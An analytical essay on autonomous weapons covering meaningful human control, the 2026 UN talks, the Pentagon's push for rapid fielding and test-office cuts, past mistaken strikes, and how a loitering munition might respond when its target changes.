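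Another of Human Rights Watch's criticisms is less convincing. The organization says that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers force against the wrong target but no longer covers other unintended damage. However, the definition still includes excessive collateral damage, and the official said that the change was meant to broaden it. The organization's criticism of exports is more convincing. The directive allows them, and they end exclusive American control of a weapon, so a foreign commander may have intentions for it that the American testers never considered.

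The case for a ban rests on more than prediction. Amoroso and Tamburrini give three arguments for human control: autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with the law of war, nobody might be criminally responsible for what they did, and leaving decisions about life and death to a machine would violate human dignity. Better forecasts of a weapon's behaviour would weaken the argument about compliance and perhaps the one about responsibility, but not the argument from dignity, which applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. Heller concedes that no one can rebut the dignity argument, only accept or reject its premises.

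*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies directly to the claim about compliance. The principle of distinction forbids combatants to target civilians and requires them to aim at military objectives. According to the article, the principle governs how people use weapons and doesn't condemn a technology as such. The article holds that a weapon must be "predictable enough for a particular mission", so anti-tank weapons that sometimes mistake construction vehicles for tanks may be lawful in one area and unlawful in another.

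The article illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and the target is valuable enough that the attacker may lawfully accept up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whom it recognizes by their uniforms, and three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the attacker may use the drone and must prefer it to the bomb. A critic could object that the drone singles out the cleaner holding the mop, while the bomb kills the same cleaner incidentally. The article answers that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense, and that in both cases the person has directed the attack at the command centre.

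The example depends on a great deal of knowledge about a planned target. The attacker has found the building, counted the civilians and learned which objects confuse the drone. For the radar in the village, nobody has the figures needed to make the comparison. The article allows for this, since it holds that forces may use less predictable weapons on fewer occasions, and it warns of grave risks from weapons without limits on time and area. In practice, that is close to the position of Boulanin and colleagues. The article does not fully answer Human Rights Watch, which can agree that existing law permits some of these weapons and still want a new treaty.

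### Control at the planning stage

The Dutch government has advocated a more permissive idea, the "wider loop". On this view, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, by choosing the targets, the weapon and the conditions of its use, and nobody has to approve what the weapon does after launch. Roorda's and Ekelhof's accounts of the many people who shape an attack beforehand support this idea.

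Amoroso and Tamburrini think control in the wider loop has some application to deliberate targeting, where planners know that the target exists and roughly where it is, but they call it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting. They find it deeply problematic where civilians are present, because the state keeps its duty of care towards them but gives up the means to influence events. Loitering weapons make this worse, since conditions can change after the decision to launch them. The ICRC also considered that control in the wider loop doesn't adequately capture what the law requires.

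Amoroso and Tamburrini instead propose a five-level scale of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two highest levels would be the norm, and states would have to agree on every exception.

| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | Everywhere |
| **L2** | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. | Everywhere |
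| **L3** | A program selects a target and a person must approve it. | Planned targets, and unplanned ones in places such as deserts or the high seas if a person confirms that no civilians are there |
| **L4** | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it. | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles |
| **L5** | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement. | Nowhere |

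Under these rules, an operator would have to pick out the radar in the village, or choose it from the program's suggestions. At the known site, someone would only have to confirm that nothing relevant had changed since the planners approved the attack.

The running example only partly supports the objection to the wider loop, because commanders can control some attacks on unplanned targets in advance. Planners can attach conditions to the mission, so they can decide more about an unforeseen target than Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest. They might forbid the munition to attack within 300 metres of any building on its map. It would then spare the radar in the village, as the commander would have wished, although nobody expected a radar there. If the radar had instead started transmitting on a bare ridge, the planners' general decision about radars of that type might have been enough.

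Their control fails when something relevant happens after launch and the munition can't detect it. A family fleeing the fighting may have stopped beside the truck, in a field with no buildings on the map. Or the aircraft may have turned back at 03:50, so that destroying the radar would gain little and no longer justify much risk to anyone nearby. A commander who learned of either would probably call off the attack. Planners can't write a condition for every such event, and the chance that one occurs grows with each hour the munition circles. It could also happen at the known site, where a bus could stop at 03:39. The distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting therefore roughly matches a more basic one, between facts the planners had and facts that arose too late for them to use. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules partly reflect this, since they require a last confirmation even for planned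 targets and are less strict in empty places.

Heller defends early decisions for a different reason, which is that people think worst during a fight and tend to trust a machine too much or too little. Critics want a person to supervise the weapon at that point. Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term from M. L. Cummings. Before the battle, with time to deliberate, people would select a lawful target or class of targets and then make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers.

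This is a good reason to let planners set the rule about buildings, because they are more likely to get it right at a desk than an operator is with twenty seconds left. But even with more time to think, the planner doesn't know about the family in the field, whereas an operator looking at the camera image might see them.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts held most of the discussions. Its mandate, repeated in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate elements of an "instrument", but it did not specify whether the instrument would be binding.

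The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 was close to the position of the ICRC and SIPRI study. It would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". The last phrase matters for the radar in the village because it focuses on the particular attack rather than the weapon's average record.

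The draft also said that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It said they should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and include realistic simulations in testing. These measures were recommendations, unlike the prohibition. The draft classed a weapon as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, so the experts distinguished setting those parameters from selecting a target.

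The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, saying that the agreed elements require human judgment and control. He said their measures against risk depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which keeps the concern with predictability. His summary didn't mention the limits on targets, area, duration and number. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption, which is consistent with that timing.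 Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

The treaty's review conference in November gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states again put off deciding whether it will be binding. An earlier proposal had described an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that phrase was removed during the final night, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the outcome as a failure, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward. The experts may still include limits on area, time and targets, but the mandate no longer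 requires them to. Until they finish, the general law of war applies, and each government decides for itself how predictable a weapon must be before its forces may use it.

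## The case for fielding early and correcting in use

Advocates of early fielding agree with the sceptics that no trial can reproduce the next battle, but they see this as a reason to field a weapon sooner. They argue that if the most useful information about a weapon comes only from combat, a force has to use it in combat to get that information.

Their argument starts from how quickly enemies adapt. Suppose testers spend a year trying the radar-hunting munition against the enemy's current radars, decoys and jammers. If the enemy changes something important every month, it will have made about twelve changes by the time the munition passes. The test report may be accurate, but only for the air defences as they were before those changes. A longer, more careful programme could make this worse by giving the enemy more time to change.

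Delay can also lead to deaths. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Steckler (2026) attributes the deaths of hundreds of US soldiers and marines to the years it took to deliver mine-resistant vehicles during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the munition isn't ready, pilots may have to fly through the corridor while the battery still works, or the commander may shell the village with artillery. An imperfect munition should therefore be compared with what forces would do without it. Investigators can also trace an accident to a faulty weapon more easily than they can trace a lost aircraft to a slow test schedule.

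The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted much of this reasoning in an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy covers all military AI, including office software, but when applied to weapons, his statement implies accepting more departures from user intent to move faster.

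Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, five months before NSPM-11 told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, so it can't waive the operational testing that Congress requires. The reviews in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute, so the board might be able to waive them, but the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

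### From a reported miss to new software

Advocates have in mind a cycle that begins when an operator reports that a munition circled above a transmitting radar and didn't attack. The unit sends engineers the recorded signal, the camera images and the munition's log. The engineers find that the radar's crew has started using a new signal pattern. They add it to the signal library or retrain the recognition model, check the new version and send it to the units for their next munitions. The cycle begins again when the enemy changes something else.

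Hegseth wants this feedback "within days not years". A commentary in Defense Daily concludes from the war in Ukraine that updates must reach the front within 48 to 72 hours. Travis Metz, who managed the Pentagon's programme to buy small attack drones, told senators in March 2026 that companies may retrain the models in their drones nightly or weekly (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

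Correcting a munition in use helps only if engineers can update it faster than the enemy adapts. If the enemy changes its signals every 14 days and engineers need three days to respond, the munition works for about 11 days in every 14. If the engineers need three weeks, each update arrives after the enemy has changed its signals again.

### Ukraine's battlefield updates

Ukraine comes closest to fielding early and correcting in use. Before 2022, testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average, and Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had just visited Odesa, told the March hearing that Ukrainians were producing new versions of their drones every two weeks. In an interview about interceptor drones with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tymochko described the contest with Russia as "always action and counteraction" and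 stressed that engineers need quick feedback from battlefield tests.

Russia works in a similar way. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian forces try improvised changes to the Geran, a one-way attack drone, in combat. Over weeks rather than years, they standardize the changes that work and discard the others. A Ukrainian defence that had just passed a year-long trial would therefore face drones its testers had never seen.

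Some of the resulting improvements are large. When jamming cut the radio links between drones and pilots, some units switched to fibre-optic cables, and companies added software that keeps a drone flying towards a target its pilot has selected. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. One Ukrainian company supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone.

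However, most of this evidence concerns drones that people fly. Steckler found that forces had not adopted fully autonomous systems at scale, partly because human pilots still outperform them, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Its defence ministry also requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026).

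A pilot can stop an attack on the wrong object and tell engineers afterwards what went wrong. If a munition selects its own target and has no video link, nobody can do either. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that engineers can quickly fix drones that fail to reach their targets, but much weaker evidence that they could fix a weapon that chooses the wrong targets.

### New American organizations

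The Pentagon has begun to copy parts of the Ukrainian system. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the body Gallego asked about, works on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. Major General Steven Marks, its director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that engineers work beside operators "at the tactical edge" and solve problems as they arise.

Metz's programme, Drone Dominance, buys smaller drones after short trials by the people who would use them. In early 2026 it invited 25 companies to Fort Benning in Georgia for 14 days. About 100 service members had two hours of training on each system, then scored the drones on missions, such as hitting a target ten kilometres away, and on whether they would take them to war. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones from the winners and to repeat the competition every six months. Shaheen objected that six months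 was far too slow compared with Ukraine's two weeks. Metz answered a similar question by saying that the software changes much faster than the aircraft.

These trials are a sensible way to test whether soldiers can use a drone. They are less useful for learning which objects a drone would attack on its own, because people chose the targets. Metz told senators that operators were always "on the loop", and the programme planned to require more autonomy in later rounds.

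On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed a much larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Combatant commands direct forces from several services, usually for one region or function. Vincent reports that planners in a team called Project Agincourt want to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, but the planners add in their memo that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

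A single headquarters could shorten the path from a unit's complaint to a software change. It would also have an interest in finding that its own weapons work, so it would need an outside check.

### The cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30 and expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year.

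Accounts of the office's size before the order differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. By either count, the order removed well over half of the civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 authorized posts by January 2026. The teams for air and land warfare recovered least, with a combined 33 posts before the order, 8 after it and 11 in January.

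The office's oversight list also shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for prototypes and new weapons. Staff at the office told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. Drones developed quickly are likely candidates for such a route.

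The remaining staff took on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. GAO reports that they saw a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls and identified a gap in expertise on electronic warfare, the field in which a radar-hunting munition operates. The office also lost access to its contractor's test data for about two months. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of military AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026.

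GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of harm. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, and the services still run their own tests. But the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because undocumented shortfalls are hard to confirm later.

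Outsiders now have less information as well. According to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon was ending the public reports.

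Hegseth defended his wider changes to weapons buying in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade makes sense if the added risk is wasting Pentagon money on a drone that doesn't work. But if the drone attacks the wrong truck, people on the battlefield bear the risk instead of the buyers. The argument for fielding weapons quickly also doesn't require cutting testers, since somebody has to collect the combat data and judge whether an update worked.

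### Modernizing tests instead of removing them

Critics of the old system have a reasonable complaint about how the Pentagon tests. In a December 2025 audit, GAO found that policies for the programmes that take most weapons spending largely omitted early involvement of testers, repeated testing and regular feedback from users. According to the congressional letter, the department had addressed none of the audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026, so it cut its test office before making these improvements.

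Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants testing "modernized, not eliminated". He would match the amount of testing to the weapon. Users could field-test cheap drones with narrow abilities, as Ukrainians do, while platforms capable of complex operations would get close scrutiny before being fielded. He also proposes better simulations and drone ranges, and staff who attack the systems as an enemy would, by fooling sensors or poisoning training data.

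Steckler gives examples of failures from both rushed fielding and slow testing. The rushed M-16 rifle failed often in Vietnam, and the Army issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. The American Switchblade, a loitering munition, underperformed against jamming in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limits in its initial testing. Advocates of early fielding could cite it as proof that American tests were out of date, but better tests against jamming might also have exposed the problem.

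Weak testing can slow the learning that advocates want, because a weapon that commanders don't trust enough to use produces no data. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat, a defense official told Steckler.

His proposal suits the munition fairly well, provided that the amount of testing isn't based on the munition's low price. It is better based on the harm a wrong choice could do, because a low price limits only the force's loss when the munition fails, not the village's.

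### Who bears the cost of learning

A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side didn't worry about fielding equipment that might fail: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That rule is reasonable when the soldier who chose the drone suffers most of the consequences if it fails. The family in the village didn't choose the munition and can't stop others from using it. Soldiers may also have little choice when their commanders order them to use a new weapon or when another unit launches it nearby.

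Who is harmed by an error also affects what engineers learn from it. When the munition ignores a real radar and aircraft come under fire, the pilots report it the same morning, but there may be nobody to report an attack on a farm vehicle twelve kilometres behind the front. Engineers get a full log from a munition that destroys itself only if it transmitted the log before impact, which jamming can prevent.

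UNITED24 Media reports, citing the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that Ukrainian forces sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with no video link. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for the attack. Even if it is accurate, an inspection like this can show what was destroyed but may not show why a drone chose that target or whether someone else had been there.

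Missing reports can push updates in the wrong direction. In an invented example, engineers hear about every radar the munition misses but only a fifth of its attacks on wrong objects, so they make the software accept looser matches.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Radars missed, all reported** | 20 | 8 |
| **Wrong objects attacked** | 10 | 25 |
| **Wrong attacks that engineers hear about** | 2 | 5 |
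| **Mistakes in the engineers' records** | 22 | 13 |
| **Actual mistakes** | 30 | 33 |

The records show a clear improvement, but the munition now makes more mistakes, including many more dangerous ones. Faster updates would only make the software worse sooner. Retraining can also cause new faults directly. Steckler describes self-driving cars that, after engineers trained them on crash data, swerved so hard that they crashed more often. So even a quick update needs some retesting.

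Armed forces can suppress bad news that everyone involved already knows. For about a decade, the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Some units left the drones behind when they deployed. But the Army rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to object. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to pairing the aircraft. Steckler proposes anonymous channels for reporting failing systems, which would help only with faults that soldiers see and so would miss an attack that none of them witnessed.

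Engineers could also collect the combat data they need without letting a weapon choose targets by itself. The munition could mark the radar it would attack and leave the decision to an operator. Engineers would still get real signals, real decoys and a record of the munition's mistakes, and the operator could prevent many of those mistakes from killing anyone. The operator would need a working link to the munition. Heavy jamming may cut a radio link, but a fibre-optic cable can maintain the connection over shorter distances.

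Advocates of early fielding therefore have to show that engineers can find and fix faults faster than the enemy creates new ones. The engineers' records must include attacks on the wrong people and objects about as reliably as failures to attack, or the fixes may do harm. Advocates must also show that waiting would lead to more deaths than learning in combat does, counting civilians as well as their own troops, and that engineers couldn't learn the same things from supervised use. Ukraine's record with piloted drones supports the claim about speed, but there is little public evidence on any of these points for weapons that select their own targets.

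## Whether a planned strike still matches its plan on arrival

A planned strike is easier for an autonomous weapon than an unplanned one, because planners have already studied the target, chosen a warhead to suit it and estimated who might be nearby.

Experience with human shooters suggests that this preparation protects civilians. CNA (2018), an American research organization that analyses military operations, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009 the international force moved more of the work into planning, such as by recording what normal civilian life looked like in an area. CNA found that the changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. The force changed several things at once, so it's hard to say how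 much the planning alone contributed.

A strike plan can be wrong because the target has changed since it was last observed, or because the planners were mistaken about it from the start. A weapon that works properly will still carry out that plan.

### Four conditions for success

The attack on the radar at the known site succeeds only if four conditions hold. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

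| Condition | Probability | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Planners identified the right object** | 0.95 | The truck at the site is a civilian weather radar. |
| **It is still there and still a lawful target** | 0.90 | The crew has driven the radar away. |
| **The weapon reaches it** | 0.95 | Somebody typed the wrong coordinates. |
| **The weapon functions** | 0.97 | The warhead doesn't explode. |

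Multiplying the four values gives about 0.79, so roughly one strike in five fails, although no single condition fails more than one time in ten. Engineers who test the munition mostly measure whether it reaches its aim point and functions, so they would report a success rate of about 0.92. Even a perfect munition would raise the overall success rate only to about 0.86.

In about 13 of every 100 such strikes, the munition would reach its aim point and explode as designed, but the intended target would not be there or would no longer be lawful to attack. In about 7, the target would still be there and lawful to attack, but the munition would fail to reach its aim point or explode as designed. In the product, a warhead that explodes in an empty field and one that kills a family also each count as one failed strike, so evaluators need a separate count of unintended engagements.

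Multiplying the values is always justified if each is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. If evaluators instead take the four rates from separate sets of trials, the product is exact only if the conditions are independent. They may not be, since an enemy who expects an attack might move the radar and jam the munition's navigation on the same night. With these values the possible error is modest, because overall success would be 0.77 if no two failures ever occurred in the same strike and 0.90 if they overlapped as much as possible.

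Dependence between errors matters much more when people check each other's work. If two reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same targets because both consult the same outdated database, one in ten still gets through.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for the headquarters of a military procurement agency. The bombs killed three journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. US Under Secretary of State Pickering, explaining the attack to the Chinese government, said, "Our weapons hit the target they were aimed at" (*State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*).

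The CIA knew that the intended target, a headquarters, was at Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the air force needed coordinates, and none of the three maps that officers consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer took the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile away and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, wrongly assuming that buildings on neighbouring streets were numbered in the same way. The real headquarters stood about 300 metres from the building that the officer picked. The CIA's director, Tenet (1999), told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that this method gives only an approximate location. The target file contained no warning about this, so later reviewers assumed that the location was accurate.

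The reviewers checked for nearby embassies, but US databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. According to Pickering, the list of targets and the list of buildings to spare were not compiled independently, so both contained the same error. Part of the review only compared the coordinates in the file with those an analyst had already entered in the database. Tenet explained that agencies built these databases to catalogue targets and paid little attention to places nobody meant to attack. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that Tenet had raised the problem with the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing.

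One intelligence officer, who had no part in choosing the target, remembered that the agency was a block away from it. The officer phoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and found information supporting this that evening, but left for training before passing it on. On 7 May the officer learned that the building was on that night's list, called Naples again and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The strike went ahead, and staff in Europe later said they had understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency.

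These accounts come from the government that dropped the bombs, though they are detailed and unflattering to it. They give no error rate. Tenet said the allies struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors, but an attack on the wrong warehouse is much less likely to lead to a congressional hearing than an attack on an embassy.

### Outdated and mistyped coordinates in 2025 and 2026

A similar failure apparently killed far more people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, when a strike destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 deaths, most of them children. Iranian officials reported at least 175.

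The school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that US officers had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to prepare the coordinates for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The data still labelled the school as military, although a fence built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Just Security adds that the school had had an online presence for years.

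Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites an official who said that a US intelligence analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets didn't know. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of American reporting, says that the analyst's note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. A former Pentagon official also told the Associated Press that the department's list of places not to attack was well known to be out of date.

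*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed database alerts about severely outdated intelligence because they wanted targets quickly at the start of the war. Planners had files on these targets well in advance, but they seem to have checked them as hurriedly as in dynamic targeting.

Accounts of AI's role in the attack have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. By September, according to CCTV, Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. Some staff had expected the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform from the American company Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Both accounts may be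 right. If people skipped a check they thought the software was doing, it could have contributed to the attack without selecting the school.

Most of this relies on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings in October. *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth as saying on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the military intended to wait until after the November elections.

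South Korea published its findings on a smaller accident within days. On 6 March 2025, during a live-fire exercise, two KF-16 fighters dropped eight 500-pound bombs on a village in Pocheon, outside the training range. The bombs injured 31 people, including 19 civilians (Korea Times, 2025). Planners had chosen the right target, but a pilot preparing the flight typed 00 instead of 05 in the latitude. The Asia Business Daily's *Air Force* reports that the crews then missed three chances to catch the error. An equipment fault had forced the second pilot to re-enter the coordinates by hand, this time correctly, so the two jets took off with different targets. The lead pilot noticed that the terrain looked unfamiliar but trusted the flight data and hurried to meet the scheduled time. The second pilot concentrated on staying in formation and released the bombs when the leader did.

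In April, according to The Asia Business Daily, defence ministry investigators confirmed the cause, and the squadron and battalion commanders faced criminal charges. The air force now wants pilots to compare coordinates with each other before the final phase of an attack. The strike failed one of the four conditions because the bombs did not reach the target, although neither inquiry blamed the bombs.

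These cases qualify Heller's argument that people decide better before a battle than during it. Early decisions do get more thought, but once a mistaken one is in the file, everyone who handles it later has a reason to assume that somebody else has checked it.

### When the target has driven away

The file on the Minab school had years to go out of date, but a truck-mounted radar can leave in minutes. The 0.90 probability that the target is still in place therefore depends on how recently somebody looked. If the radar has a 2% chance of leaving each hour, the chance that it is still there is about 90% after five hours and only 38% after two days. In the running example, reconnaissance found the radar two days before the strike, so planners would need to look again shortly before 03:40.

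Suppose the radar leaves at 03:25 and drives at 40 km/h. When the munition arrives 15 minutes later, the radar may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the site. If nothing restricts its movement, that is an area of π × 10², or about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after half an hour it is four times as large. The edge of the area reaches the village 12 kilometres away after 18 minutes.

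Roads reduce the area to search. If only three unbranched roads lead away from the site, the munition has to search 30 kilometres of road instead of the whole circle. But the crew may have stopped after two minutes and parked under trees.

A munition that flies at 100 km/h and can examine a strip 500 metres wide covers 50 square kilometres an hour. It would need more than six hours to search the original 314 square kilometres once, and the radar could keep moving during that time. The munition's radio receiver may detect the radar from much farther away, but only when the radar's crew has it switched on.

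A larger area also contains more objects that the munition might mistake for the radar. If there were one similar-looking truck for every 20 square kilometres, the circle would contain about 16. The planners estimated the possible damage around the known site, so their estimate would not apply to a truck parked beside a petrol station eight kilometres away.

### What the weapon does when the plan no longer holds

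The munition first needs a way to detect changes. It could compare its camera image with a reference picture in the target file, or check for the expected radar signal. Such a check might have stopped the bombing in Pocheon, because the ground didn't look as it should have. It probably wouldn't have stopped the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, since the reference picture would have shown the embassy itself, and Pickering said that satellite images showed no flag or other marking on it. In Minab, a check might have worked if the reference picture dated from before the conversion, or if the software could recognize a school. These checks can therefore catch some changes since planning and some errors in the coordinates, but they will usually miss the error when the target file describes the wrong building.

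The check also stops some attacks on valid targets. Under the illustrative values, the target is valid in about 86 of 100 strikes and invalid in about 14. If the check stops 80% of attacks on invalid targets and 10% of attacks on valid ones, it prevents roughly 12 mistaken attacks and cancels roughly 9 valid ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistaken attacks would hit.

In the simplest design, the munition strikes even if the check fails. This can make sense when smoke hides a bridge from the camera, because the bridge is unlikely to have moved. It makes little sense for a mobile radar, because the munition may hit the radar's old position and whoever is there now. The lead pilot at Pocheon in effect made the same choice to strike anyway by trusting the coordinates over the view from the cockpit.

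A munition that **aborts** might fly home, or crash in a place planners chose beforehand. Aborting best protects people near the site, but it leaves the battery working, and the commander still wants to send aircraft through the corridor at 04:00. An abort helps the commander only if headquarters learns of it in time to hold the aircraft back. If the munition can't send a message, planners should treat its silence as a sign the radar may still be working. People can also order an abort remotely, but they need a link to the weapon and a clear message. The officer who called Naples couldn't get a clear message through.

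The munition could instead **loiter** over the site until the radar transmits again. If the crew has only switched the radar off, this option stays closest to the original target selection. But waiting uses up the 20 minutes before the aircraft arrive, and the planners' estimate of who is nearby gets older. If the munition attacks at 04:10, it may destroy the right radar after the aircraft have turned back.

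To **ask**, the munition sends its picture to an operator and waits for a decision. Of the five choices, only this one lets the user state a new intention after seeing what has changed. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Asking requires a working link, and designers still have to specify what the munition does if nobody answers.

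Finally, the munition can **search** for the radar. This departs furthest from what the user approved, because the software replaces "the radar at this site" with "a radar that matches this description". It might find the right truck, or another radar of the same type that poses no threat to the corridor. Planners can limit the search, as the Pentagon's directive requires, but a limit tight enough to keep their damage estimate useful may make the search pointless, because the truck would leave a one-kilometre circle after 90 seconds.

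Planners can choose and combine these responses before launch. For the radar, they might set the munition to loiter until 03:50, then request instructions, and abort if it receives none by 03:55, which leaves five minutes to warn the aircraft. For a bridge, they might allow it to strike through smoke. The choice is then part of the recorded user intent, and testers can move the radar during a trial to check whether the munition responds as the planners specified.

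## Whether a weapon chooses unplanned targets as its user would

When a radar unexpectedly starts transmitting from a village, the munition has no target file for it and can compare it only with a target profile, which describes a kind of object that people have decided the munition may attack. The profile for a radar might combine a range of frequencies, a pulse pattern and the outline of a truck with an antenna on top.

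### From sensor to attack

The munition selects its target in six steps, and people influence each of them before launch.

| Step | What the munition does | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | Records radio signals and camera images | The sensors and the search area |
| **Detection** | Separates a possible object from the background | How faint a signal counts |
| **Classification** | Compares the object with the profile and gives it a score | The profile and the training examples |
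| **Threshold** | Treats the object as a target if the score is high enough | The minimum score |
| **Prioritization** | Ranks the targets if it finds several | The order of preference |
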